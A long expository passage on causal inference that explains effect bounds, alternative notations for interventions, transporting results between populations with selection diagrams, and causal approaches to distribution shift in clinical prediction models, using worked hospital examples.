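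That range is too wide to show whether the treatment helps or harms. Bounds calculated this way always include zero when the treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no. A further assumption can narrow them. Suppose doctors are confident that the treatment never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it. Then the 350 patients who recovered untreated would also recover with treatment, so the recovery rate if everyone were treated is at least 0.635. The same assumption means that the rate if no one were treated is at most 0.635. The effect is now between 0 and 43.5 percentage points, but this range excludes harm only because of the doctors' assumption.

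Researchers can also use experiments on other variables to bound an effect that no experiment has measured directly. *A Characterization of Interventional Distributions in Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (Tian, Kang and Pearl, 2006) derives inequalities that the results of different interventions must satisfy, and these can be used to calculate the bounds.

### Estimating an identifiable effect

A formula is useful only if the data contain the cases it refers to. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) states that the algorithm requires a positive probability for each value being set, given its measured direct causes, and for every event that the formula conditions on. Even when the algorithm succeeds, the effect is identifiable only if these conditions hold. If the algorithm fails, the effect is not identifiable, even if every combination of values occurs. For example,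 if the clinic never invited patients with low scores, the formula could not use the records of invited patients, because it needs the treatment rate among those with low scores.

A combination that is possible but rare can also make the estimate unreliable. In the original hospital example, doctors treated 100 of the 500 mild cases. Suppose they had treated only 5, with the same underlying recovery rates and the same treatment of severe cases. The back-door formula would still give mild cases half the weight, so half of the estimate for universal treatment would depend on five people. Each one who failed to recover would lower the estimate by ten percentage points. There is a 44% chance that all five would recover, which would suggest that the treatment always works in mild cases.

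| Mild cases treated | 100 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, recovery rate of treated mild cases | 3.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Standard error, effect of treatment | 3.3 points | 8.4 points |
| Approximate 95% interval around an effect of 12.5 points | 6 to 19 | −4 to 29 |

From a typical sample with 100 treated mild cases, the hospital could conclude that the treatment helps, but with five it could not rule out harm. It would then need about 6,500 patients instead of 1,000 to restore the original precision. In a sample of 200 patients, where each mild case has a 1% chance of being treated, there is a 37% chance that no mild case is treated, and the formula could not be calculated.

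Unlike confounding, this problem shrinks as the data grow, but adjusting for many variables makes it worse. Twenty yes-or-no variables divide patients into more than a million groups, most of which will be empty in any realistic data set. Analysts then have to make assumptions about how the groups resemble one another, usually by fitting a statistical model, and an error in that model can bias the estimate even if the causal graph is right.

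More complicated formulas require estimating more conditional probabilities. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Efficient inference of interventional distributions*, give what they describe as the first efficient version of the identification algorithm for a finite number of observations, under some additional assumptions. If several formulas are correct, an analyst can pick the one that relies least on rare cases. In the clinic example, the records of invited and uninvited patients give the same answer in theory, but if few uninvited patients received treatment, the invited patients' records will give a more precise estimate of what treatment does.

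## Other ways to write the same distinction

The do-operator adds a symbol to probability theory, and some statisticians think ordinary probability is enough. They have proposed other notations, all of which give a recovery rate of 67.5% under universal treatment and 55% under a ban in the hospital example. Each notation also requires an assumption about what stays the same when the ministry takes over the choice of treatment, and this assumption can't be derived from the hospital's records.

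### Intervention variables

In 1993 Pearl used a notation that adds the switch variable F from the proof of Rule 2 to the graph, here pointing into treatment X. If F = 1 the ministry orders treatment for everyone, if F = 0 it bans treatment, and if F is idle the doctors choose as usual. P(y | do(x)) becomes P(y | F = x), which is ordinary conditioning.

With severity Z affecting both treatment and recovery Y, d-separation gives two independence statements:

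Z ⊥ F

Y ⊥ F | X, Z

The first means that the mix of severe and mild cases is the same whoever chooses the treatment. The second means that, among patients with the same severity and the same treatment, the recovery rate doesn't depend on who chose. The adjustment formula follows from the laws of probability:

P(y | F = x) = Σ_z P(y | F = x, z) P(z | F = x)

= Σ_z P(y | F idle, x, z) P(z | F idle)

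The last line uses only the hospital's records and gives 0.675 for treatment. A simpler statement, Y ⊥ F | X, would justify comparing the raw recovery rates, but it is false here because 57% of treated patients recover when F is idle and 67.5% recover when F = 1.

Rule 1 of the do-calculus stays as it was, because it concerns only observations, and the other two rules turn into statements about F. Let Z now stand for whatever variable a rule acts on, and let F_Z be the variable that controls it. In the graph without the arrows into X,

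- Rule 2 exchanges do(z) for z if Y ⊥ F_Z | X, Z, W
- Rule 3 drops do(z) if Y ⊥ F_Z | X, W

In this form, Rule 3 no longer needs its exception for ancestors of W. In the heating and pond example, F and the weather both point into the heating, so the heating is a collider. A warm radiator is an effect of the heating, so observing it opens the path from F through the heating and the weather to the pond. The test therefore fails, and the reader doesn't have to remember which arrows to delete.

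The statistician Philip Dawid expressed "a strong preference" for this form in a comment on Pearl's 1995 paper. He argued that the effect of an intervention depends only on conditional distributions, which are far easier to estimate than the functions in structural equations. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) adds that a causal graph without F looks exactly like a graph that records only conditional independencies, so readers can't tell the two apart. When F is included, the independence statements contain all of the graph's causal content. For example, the hospital graph has no intervention variable for severity, so it doesn't specify what setting severity would do. Pearl's graphs imply that every variable can be set, and James Robins objected in 1995 that this includes age and sex.

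F has no probability distribution, because nobody needs to guess how likely the ministry is to act. Z ⊥ F means that Z has the same distribution for every value of F. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (Constantinou and Dawid, 2015) gives conditions under which the usual rules for conditional independence also hold for statements like this.

Dawid examines what would justify such statements by introducing another variable, the treatment the doctors intend to give, whether or not the patient receives it. Suppose the ministry orders treatment for everyone. The patients whom the doctors would have treated anyway recover at a rate of 57%, as in the records. The others are mostly mild cases and recover at a rate of 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 78%. The average recovery rate is 67.5%.

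Rule 2 therefore combines two claims in this example. The first, which Dawid calls distributional consistency, is that patients respond to a treatment the same way whether a doctor chose it or the ministry ordered it. The second, ignorability, is that the doctors' intention carries no further information about recovery. Ignorability fails for the patients as a whole, as the gap between 57% and 78% shows, but it holds among patients of equal severity.

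Pearl agreed in 1995 that intervention variables have several advantages. But he preferred structural equations because he found them a more natural way to think about how data arise, and because they help with questions about the causes of a past event.

### Potential outcomes

Many statisticians and economists use a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational studies in 1974. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if treated and Y(0) if not. The hospital sees only one of them, so estimating an effect is a missing-data problem. P(Y(x) = y) means the same as P(y | do(x)).

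The adjustment formula needs two assumptions. Consistency means that Y equals Y(x) for every patient who received x. Conditional ignorability, written Y(x) ⊥ X | Z, means that among patients of equal severity, treatment is unrelated to how they would respond. Then

P(Y(x) = y) = Σ_z P(Y(x) = y | z) P(z)

= Σ_z P(Y(x) = y | x, z) P(z) (ignorability)

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z) (consistency)

Rubin's framework takes Y(x) as given, while Pearl derives it from a structural causal model by replacing the equation for X with X = x and solving for Y. In the hospital model, Y(x) = 1 if U_Y < r(x, Z). Once Z is fixed, Y(x) depends only on U_Y and the doctors' choice depends only on U_X. These disturbances are independent, so conditional ignorability holds. The same argument works for any set of variables that satisfies the back-door criterion.

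Guido Imbens and Rubin argued in their comment on Pearl's 1995 paper that graphs leave out much of what researchers know. A graph has the same arrow from treatment to recovery whether the treatment helps everyone or only the sick. In trials where some people don't follow their assignment, researchers often assume that nobody does the opposite of what they are told, taking the treatment if assigned to the control group and refusing it if assigned to treatment. This assumption, called monotonicity, lets them estimate the average effect among people who comply, but the usual graph is the same with or without it. Imbens and Rubin also mentioned experiments with clustered units or effects that carry over from one treatment to the next. They feared that graphs could "lull the researcher into a false sense of confidence".

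Pearl answered that the equations or probabilities that accompany a graph can include such details. He added that, by the same logic, teaching calculus to physics students would be dangerous because they might overlook its assumptions.

In the 2009 survey, Pearl went on the attack, arguing that hardly anyone can judge whether ignorability holds without a graph. The assumptions behind the front-door formula show why. For smoking (X), tar (Z) and cancer (Y), one of them is

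Z(x) ⊥ {X, Y(z)}

In words, the tar that people would have at a given level of smoking is independent of the combination of how much they actually smoke and whether they would get cancer at a given level of tar. The graph represents this by having no arcs between tar and either smoking or cancer.

Pearl also quotes Paul Rosenbaum's advice that there is "little or no reason to avoid adjustment for a true covariate", meaning a variable that describes people before treatment. This advice can go wrong when the covariate is a collider.

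Pearl has the better argument about choosing what to adjust for, and Imbens and Rubin have the better one about assumptions like monotonicity, which the three rules of do-calculus can't use. In 2009, Pearl recommended combining the approaches by stating the assumptions in a graph, translating them into potential outcomes, and doing the algebra there.

### Single-world intervention graphs

Thomas Richardson and James Robins published a graph in 2013 that does this translation automatically. As Dawid describes it, the analyst splits the treatment node in two. One half, X, is the treatment the patient would naturally get, and it keeps the incoming arrows. The other half, x, is the value someone sets, and it keeps the outgoing arrows. The outcome becomes Y(x). In the hospital example the graph is

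Z → X, Z → Y(x), x → Y(x)

The only path between X and Y(x) runs through severity (Z), so conditioning on severity blocks it, and the analyst can read Y(x) ⊥ X | Z off the graph. These graphs are called "single-world" because each covers only one value of x, so Y(1) and Y(0) never appear in the same graph.

The method settled a dispute about treatments given in sequence. Suppose a patient gets a first treatment X₀ and has a response Z. A second treatment X₁ depends on that response and on a hidden trait, which also affects the response. The final outcome Y depends only on Z and X₁. Robins had a formula for the effect of setting both treatments,

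P(y | do(x₀), do(x₁)) = Σ_z P(y | x₁, z) P(z | x₀)

but his derivation assumed an independence between potential outcomes and treatment that Pearl believed no potential-outcome reading of the graph could deliver. Richardson and Robins derived it by splitting both treatment nodes. Dawid reaches the same formula with the do-calculus and, in fewer steps, with intervention variables.

### Bayes' rule

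Pearl has often said that probability theory has no way to express a fact like "mud does not cause rain". Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, reply that it can, if one probability model covers the system both before and after the intervention. Their construction has four steps:

1. Draw the causal graph for the recorded patients.
2. Give each variable a parameter for its distribution given its direct causes.
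3. Draw a second copy of the graph for a future patient, without the arrows into the treatment.
4. Connect the parameters to both copies, except the one for treatment.

The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to learn the parameters from the records and predicts the outcome in the second copy. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the calculation amounts to adding one to each count in the hospital table, so the recovery rate of treated mild patients becomes 86/102 instead of 85/100. The predictions are 0.672 with treatment and 0.551 without, close to the do-calculus results of 0.675 and 0.55, and the difference vanishes as records accumulate.

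The causal assumptions enter in the fourth step. In the hospital graph, both copies share the distribution of severity, P(z). If Z is instead a complication that the treatment causes, they share P(z | x), and the same records and starting beliefs give 0.569 with treatment and 0.699 without. Both models fit the records equally well, so we can't use Bayes' rule to choose between them. Lattimore and Rohde are right that no new symbol is needed, but the answer still depends on assumptions that the records don't contain, as Pearl says.

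Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick had reached a similar position in 1981 using exchangeability, a judgement that one group of patients can stand in for another. Pearl thinks people find such judgements much harder to make than judgements about cause and effect. *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019) presents the two-copy model as a way to derive exchangeability judgements from a causal graph.

The Bayesian method also gives an answer when the effect is not identifiable. Without records of severity, the hospital could only put bounds on the recovery rate under universal treatment. That rate is 0.285 + 0.5q, where q is the unknown share of the untreated half who would have recovered with treatment. An analyst who considers every value of q equally likely will predict about 0.535, and one who expects q to be around 0.78 will predict 0.675. More records would not make these predictions agree,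 since the records contain no information about q. Lattimore and Rohde acknowledge this and say many analysts will find it too hard to choose a sensible prior for q.

For the front-door problem, they found it impractical to work directly with the hidden variable, so they removed it with an algebraic step they call "distinctly *Pearlian*". They have no systematic way to find such steps for other graphs, whereas the do-calculus has the identification algorithm. The Bayesian method, however, accounts for the uncertainty of small samples and can work with independencies that hold only approximately.

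### Symmetries

All of these methods are usually applied to independent records from one population. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, drop that restriction and start from symmetries, which are changes to a system that leave a mechanism unchanged. Swapping two patients in the hospital's records changes none of the mechanisms, which is why counting patients is informative. Swapping a recorded patient with one treated under the ministry's order changes the mechanism for treatment but not those for severity and recovery.

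The analyst uses the symmetries to find which parts of the data are repeated, extracts those parts, computes with them, and expresses the question in terms of the result. When the records are independent, this method gives the standard identification results.

Rabel and Runge's motivating example is a production process that repeats three steps. The manufacturer wants to replace one step with a new version, which it has only tested separately, and predict what the process will produce after four rounds. The data are a time series from the existing process and two sets of test results. The question doesn't fit do(x) well, because the manufacturer is replacing a mechanism rather than holding a variable at a fixed value. The do-calculus and the identification algorithm don't apply to this more general problem, so Rabel and Runge had to develop new methods, and they leave open whether those methods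 find every answer that exists.

### What differs in practice

The notations express the assumption behind the hospital's adjustment in different ways:

| Notation | What must hold to adjust for severity |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | Severity blocks every back-door path from treatment to recovery |
| Intervention variable | Z ⊥ F and Y ⊥ F given X, Z |
| Potential outcomes | Y(x) ⊥ X given Z, and Y = Y(x) when X = x |
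| Bayesian model | Both copies share P(z) and P(y given x, z) |
| Symmetries | Swapping a recorded and a future patient preserves the mechanisms for severity and recovery |

A doctor can check the first row by asking what else influences both treatment and recovery. The other rows show more clearly that the records and the ministry's order are two different situations, and that someone has to justify applying a number from one to the other. In a causal graph, that step is part of the definition of do(x), so it is easy to overlook.

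The choice matters more for questions about a single past event. Dawid's 1995 example was whether a man's exposure to radiation at work caused his child's leukaemia. In the hospital, the corresponding question is whether a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the treatment.

Of the 400 severe patients who received treatment, 200 recovered. Without treatment, 120 of the 400 would have recovered. The treatment therefore caused at least 80 of the recoveries. It may have caused all 200, if the 120 were all among the patients who did not recover with treatment. For the 100 treated mild patients, the same reasoning gives between 5 and 20. Altogether, the treatment caused between 85 and 220 of the 285 recoveries, or 30% to 77%.

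A larger trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. In the original structural model, a patient recovers if U_Y < r(X, Z), and the treatment is responsible for 30% of the recoveries. In a second model, treated patients instead recover if U_Y > 1 − r(1, Z), and the rule for untreated patients is unchanged. Every recovery rate is the same in both models, both in the records and under any order from the ministry, but in the second model the treatment is responsible for 77% of the recoveries.

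Structural equations and potential outcomes can express this question because both allow Y(1) and Y(0) for the same patient. Dawid's approach deliberately omits that pair, and single-world graphs never show both together. The second copy in Lattimore and Rohde's model represents a new patient, so the model can't answer the question either.

If we also assume that the treatment never prevents a recovery, it is responsible for exactly 85 of the 285 recoveries. Pearl's general formula for this case adds a correction for confounding to the excess risk ratio, which epidemiologists use in court cases. Here the excess risk ratio is (0.57 − 0.70)/0.57, or −23%, and the correction is (0.70 − 0.55)/0.285, or 53%, for a total of 30%.

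Discrimination cases raise another question that do(x) can't express. A court may ask whether an employer would have hired an applicant if the applicant's race had been different but their qualifications had been the same. The question combines the applicant's race in an imagined world with their qualifications in the real one. Pearl shows that, if there is no confounding, data can still determine the average size of such an effect.

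Dawid warned in 1995 that conclusions about the causes of past events depend heavily on the assumed model, and that bounds on them are usually too wide to be useful. Pearl replied that bounds are sometimes tight, and later showed that combining an experiment with observational data can, in extreme cases, establish with probability one that one event caused another. The hospital has both kinds of data, but its range of 30% to 77% still falls on both sides of the "more probable than not" standard that courts commonly use.

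## Moving a prediction to a new population

Suppose a second hospital wants to use the first one's results, but 90% of its patients are severe cases instead of 50%. Its recovery rates if every patient is treated and if none are will differ from the first hospital's, and a model trained at the first hospital may predict badly there. This is an example of distribution shift, where a model's training data come from one distribution and the cases it has to predict come from another.

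In a structural causal model, the mechanisms determine the distribution, so if two populations have different distributions, at least one mechanism must differ between them. The second hospital can reuse the mechanisms that are the same in both populations.

### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, mark the differences on the causal graph. They start from a graph that both populations share and add a node S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ. The difference may lie in the variable's function or in the distribution of its disturbance. The result is called a selection diagram. For the two hospitals, with severity Z, treatment X and recovery Y, it has the arrows

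S → Z, Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y

As in any causal graph, the missing arrows represent the assumptions. Here the missing arrow from S to Y means patients with the same severity and treatment recover at the same rate in both hospitals. If S pointed at every variable, the hospitals might have no mechanism in common, and the first hospital's results would be useless to the second.

S is a switch, like the intervention variable F in Dawid's notation, but it changes the population instead of who chooses the treatment. If an asterisk marks the second population and s* is the switch's setting there, then

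P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

The three rules of the do-calculus apply to the right-hand side as usual. This time the final expression may contain a *do*, because the first hospital can run experiments, but no term may contain both a *do* and s*, because the second hospital has only records.

### The transport formula

For the two hospitals the derivation takes three lines:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*) (laws of probability)

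= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*) (Rule 1)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z) (Rule 3)

Rule 1 applies because severity blocks the only path from S to recovery once the arrows into treatment are gone. Rule 3 applies because treatment doesn't affect severity. The first factor comes from the first hospital, and the second hospital only has to count its severe cases. With P*(Z = 1) = 0.9,

P*(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.535

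P*(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35

Fewer patients recover than at the first hospital, but the treatment raises the recovery rate by 18.5 percentage points instead of 12.5, because it helps severe cases most.

Demographers have reweighted results like this for more than a century. The selection diagram adds a way to tell when the reweighting is right. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older on average. If the trial reports effects by age, reweighting them by New York's age distribution works. But if nobody recorded age and the trial instead reports effects by language skill, which varies with age, reweighting by language skill can fail.

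Suppose neither hospital records severity, but nurses at the first one label 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones "urgent", which makes half of all patients urgent. At the second hospital, 74% are urgent. This could be because 90% of its patients are severe cases and its nurses use the label in the same way, or because its patients are no sicker than the first hospital's and its nurses use the label more freely. If everyone were treated, 53.5% of patients would recover in the first case and 67.5% in the second. Reweighting the trial's results by the share of urgent patients gives 62.5%, which is wrong in both cases. The second hospital can't determine from the labels alone which case it is in.

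A variable that the treatment affects needs a different formula. Take the earlier example in which Z is a complication that the treatment can cause, and suppose the hospitals differ only in how often it occurs. Then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

At the first hospital, 80% of treated patients have the complication, and treatment lowers the recovery rate from 70% to 57%. If better care at the second hospital kept the complication rate among treated patients to 40%, their recovery rate would be 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.71. The treatment would then be about as good as no treatment.

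Some differences need no correction. If the hospitals differ only in how doctors choose whom to treat, S points only at X. An intervention removes that arrow, so the effect of treatment is the same in both hospitals.

### When transport is impossible

Suppose again that nobody records severity, and that the second hospital's mechanism for recovery may differ, perhaps because of its nursing. The first hospital has run a randomised trial, but the trial's result may not hold at the second hospital, whose own records are confounded by severity.

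Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, prove that no formula exists for this graph, which has an arrow and an arc from X to Y and a selection node pointing at Y. They construct two models that agree on all the available data. In both, X copies a hidden coin flip U in both hospitals, and in the first hospital Y is 1 only if X and U differ. The models disagree about the second hospital:

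- In model 1, Y is 1 only if X and U match.
- In model 2, Y is always 1.

Without intervention, X always matches the coin, so in both models nobody recovers at the first hospital and everybody recovers at the second. A trial at the first hospital gives a recovery rate of 50% in both models. But treating everyone at the second hospital gives a recovery rate of 50% in model 1 and 100% in model 2.

The same obstacle arises if the hospitals differ in their share of severe cases and neither records severity, because S then influences recovery through an unmeasured variable. The mechanism that changes can be the outcome's own or that of a variable between treatment and outcome.

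Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm, sID, that decides whether an effect can be transported in every case with one source population and one target. Like the identification algorithm, it splits the effect into pieces, one for each c-component. If no path connects S to a piece under the intervention, the algorithm takes that piece from the source population's experiments. Otherwise it tries to calculate it from the target population's records. If it can do neither, the diagram contains an s-hedge, a hedge in which S points at a variable in the smaller of the two sets. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that an s-hedge always rules out transport, so the algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists. Their follow-up, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), proves that the three rules of the do-calculus are also complete for this task.

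The formulas can be hard to guess. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the answer is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P*(t)

The terms without an asterisk come from the experiment, and the terms with one come from records of the target population. Two other variables in the graph don't appear, so nobody needs to measure them.

Later work covers the problem of using several source populations, whose combined data can determine an effect that data from any one of them cannot. According to Kivva and colleagues, the completeness proof for a general version of this problem has the same positivity gap as the earlier proofs for subgroup effects.

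### What happens to an ordinary predictor

Selection diagrams also show whether a predictor will keep working when nobody intervenes. If a set of features d-separates Y from S, the probability of Y given those features is the same in both populations. This test uses the full diagram, including the arrows into X.

Suppose a third hospital has the original mix of severe and mild cases but assigns treatment by coin toss, so S points only at X. A model trained at the first hospital on treatment alone still predicts 57% for treated and 70% for untreated patients. The true figures at the third hospital are 67.5% and 55%, so the model is also wrong about which group does better.

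The change in treatment policy doesn't alter the effect of treatment, but a predictor that uses treatment without severity becomes inaccurate, because conditioning on treatment, a collider, opens the path S → X ← Z → Y. Adding severity as a second feature blocks the path, so P(y | x, z) stays correct.

### Types of distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of the features X and the outcome Y has changed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) connects these types to causal graphs. In the table, X stands for all the features, and U is a hidden common cause.

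| Shift | Selection diagram | Stays the same | Generally changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | S → X → Y | P(y given x) | P(x), P(x given y) |
| Label shift | S → Y → X | P(x given y) | P(y), P(y given x) |
| Changed outcome mechanism (concept shift) | X → Y ← S | P(x) | P(y given x) |
| Changed feature mechanism | Y → X ← S | P(y) | P(x given y), P(y given x) |
| Confounder shift | S → U, U → X, U → Y | P(x given u), P(y given u) | P(x), P(y), P(y given x) |

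Under covariate shift, a model that has learned P(y | x) can be used unchanged, provided the training data cover the new population. A model trained only on adults has no data on children, regardless of the causal diagram. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) recommends checking this overlap against the study designs and any available feature summaries.

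Under label shift, predictions have to be corrected for the new outcome rate. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of those with the symptom are ill. In a clinic where 10% have it, the figure is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%. The symptom is still as common as before in each group, so Bayes' rule gives the right prediction given the new clinic's disease rate. If the outcome mechanism itself has changed, the old data aren't enough to estimate the new P(y | x), and outcome data from the new population are needed.

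An analyst can't always tell from the data which of these diagrams applies. Only the treatment mechanism is different at the hospital that tosses a coin, but P(y | x) changes too, as it could if the outcome mechanism had changed. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a new hospital because the monitoring equipment there gives different readings for the same patient. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution and reweight the training data, a standard correction for covariate shift. Reweighting doesn't help, and the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

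According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in P(y | x) are especially common in tabular data because the tables leave out relevant variables. They are less common in image data because people everywhere label the same picture in much the same way.

### Removing the unstable part of a predictor

If an analyst expects a mechanism to vary, one option is to drop features until the remaining ones d-separate the outcome from S. This can leave very little. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers, so the diagram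 is

smoking → cancer, smoking → aspirin, cancer → pain, aspirin → pain, S → aspirin

Aspirin is a collider between S and smoking, and pain is an effect of aspirin, so using either as a feature opens a path from S to cancer. The only stable predictor uses no features and gives every patient the average risk.

Subbaswamy and colleagues instead predict from an interventional distribution, as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use to the value on record. They call this graph surgery. The intervention deletes the arrows from S and smoking into aspirin, which leaves

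P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Neither factor on the right depends on who gets aspirin. The model can still use the fact that pain despite aspirin is more worrying than pain without it, but it no longer treats a prescription as evidence about smoking.

To see the cost, suppose half the patients smoke, 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer, and among people on aspirin, pain occurs in 60% of those with cancer and 10% of the rest. The training hospital gives aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. For a patient who takes aspirin and has pain, the three approaches can be compared with the truth under different policies:

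| Who gets aspirin | True risk | Ordinary predictor | Graph surgery | No features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly smokers (training hospital) | 54% | 54% | 40% | 10% |
| Everyone equally often | 40% | 54% | 40% | 10% |
| Mostly non-smokers (opposite policy) | 18% | 54% | 40% | 10% |

Graph surgery gives the same prediction everywhere, but that prediction is exactly right only where aspirin use is unrelated to smoking. The ordinary predictor is better at the training hospital, because a prescription there is evidence of smoking.

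For larger graphs, the method tries every set of conditioning features. It uses the identification algorithm to check whether the training data determine each interventional distribution, and of those that pass, it keeps the one that predicts best on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that this search finds a stable predictor of this kind whenever one exists, and that it succeeds wherever dropping features does. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so the search is slow when there are many features.

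Graph surgery still works when the cancer rate varies between hospitals, a case that no approach based on dropping features can handle. The factor P(cancer) must then also be removed, so the model uses only how well each diagnosis explains the pain. For the patient above, this gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86%, as if half of all patients had cancer. That figure can rank patients by how strongly their symptoms point to cancer, but it would badly mislead a doctor who read it as a risk.

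In simulations based on the aspirin graph, ordinary regression had the lowest error on populations close to the training ones, but its error grew quickly on more distant populations, while the error of graph surgery stayed low. Results on hourly bike rentals were mixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues guessed a causal graph for weather and rentals, trained on some seasons, and predicted another. Graph surgery had a lower error than ordinary regression in four of eight such tests and a higher error in the other four. Its largest gain was about 7% and its largest loss about 15%. The losses could come from mistakes in the guessed graph, since the true graph is unknown, or from seasons that were too similar for stability to help.

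### Bounds when the answer is not determined

When no transport formula exists, the data and the diagram may still limit the possible answers. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) look for the worst value that a quantity, such as a predictor's error, could take in any population consistent with the data and the diagram.

Suppose a hospital wants to use the original results but knows nothing about its own case mix. If the mechanism for recovery is the same, treating everyone gives a recovery rate between 50% (if every case is severe) and 85% (if every case is mild). Treatment raises the rate by 5 to 20 percentage points, so the hospital knows that treatment helps, but not exactly how much.

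The same reasoning bounds a predictor's average error when severity and treatment policy both vary. If error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, the model that uses treatment and severity has an average error of at most 0.25, which occurs if everyone is severe and treated. The model that uses treatment alone could have an average error of 0.37, because it predicts 70% recovery for untreated patients and only 30% of untreated severe patients recover. In the worst case, the treatment-only model is therefore less accurate than always forecasting 50%, which has an error of 0.25.

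Hidden causes generally make the worst case harder to find. Jalaldoust and colleagues use the fact that, for yes-or-no variables, people can respond to a treatment in only four ways: they recover regardless, never recover, recover only if treated, or recover only if untreated. A model of a population then reduces to the share of people in each combination of treatment status and response. Each source population's data restrict its own shares, and the selection diagram specifies which shares are equal across populations. An optimiser searches the shares that meet these constraints for the highest error. The resulting bound is tight, meaning that some population consistent with the data and the diagram reaches it. For images and other large problems, neural networks represent the mechanisms, and two populations share a network for each mechanism without a selection arrow.

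In one simulation, the outcome depends on ten causes and some hidden noise. The data also include two other features, W and Z. W is a copy of the noise, and its accuracy varies between populations. Z is usually a copy of the outcome, produced by a mechanism that is the same in every population.

| Features used | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
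| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal predictor, in the second row, has the same error in every population. The predictor in the third row uses only an effect of the outcome and does much better, because the mechanism that produces that effect is stable. Some effects of the outcome are therefore safe to use as features, and the selection diagram shows which ones.

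Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the bound to train predictors. Their algorithm finds the worst population for the current predictor, generates data from it, retrains on all the populations found so far, and repeats until the worst case stops getting worse. They tested it on telling high digits from low ones in coloured handwritten digits. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, and could have any relation to it in the target. An ordinarily trained model relied on colour and had a worst-case error of about 95%. Two methods that learn stability from several sources had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%. The new algorithm reached 25%, the best possible. As Jalaldoust and colleagues point out, the comparison is uneven, because only their algorithm was given the selection diagram, which shows that colour is unreliable.

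Other researchers have extended the idea. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) bounds an effect in a target population by splitting the effect into factors and bounding each factor using a suitable source experiment. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) covers populations that differ only in the distribution of a hidden common cause, and trains a predictor for the worst plausible population.

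### The 2026 framework for healthcare

Butler and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure for people who build clinical models. It has four stages:

1. **Conceptualise the problem.** Choose the outcome, the available features and the places where the model will run.
2. **Describe it causally.** Draw the graph and add a node for each expected shift.
3. **Check feasibility.** Find out which features are stable, whether they predict well enough, and whether the model may adapt after deployment.
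4. **Choose a strategy.** Options include dropping features, reweighting, editing the training data and retraining.

For the second stage, they suggest looking for three kinds of shift. The patients may differ, for example in age or in how ill they are. The hospital may select, treat or measure them differently. Or the meaning of a diagnosis may change, as it did when doctors redefined sepsis in terms of organ dysfunction instead of inflammation.

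In one of three case studies by Butler and colleagues, a model predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Its features are a blood or spinal-fluid marker and a prescription for the drug donepezil. In a clinic that prescribes donepezil only for advanced symptoms, the prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. A model trained there would raise false alarms in a clinic that prescribes the drug early. Butler and colleagues recommend using the marker alone, unless data from the new clinic are available in advance to correct for its policy.

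Another case study is about predicting readmission for heart failure. A specialised hospital admits people who have either bad heart failure or severe asthma, so among its patients asthma seems to protect against heart failure. A community hospital with looser admission rules will not show the same pattern. The proposed remedy is to weight each patient by the inverse of their probability of admission, which requires data on people the hospital turned away.

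The framework is less strict than graph surgery. Butler and colleagues allow that an unstable feature may be worth keeping if the shift is weak, and they suggest stress-testing the model to see how much it depends on that feature. They warn that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in workflow or professional norms may be hard to represent as arrows. The case studies illustrate the reasoning but do not measure how well the resulting models predict, so they are not yet evidence that the procedure improves care.

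### Knowing which mechanisms did not change

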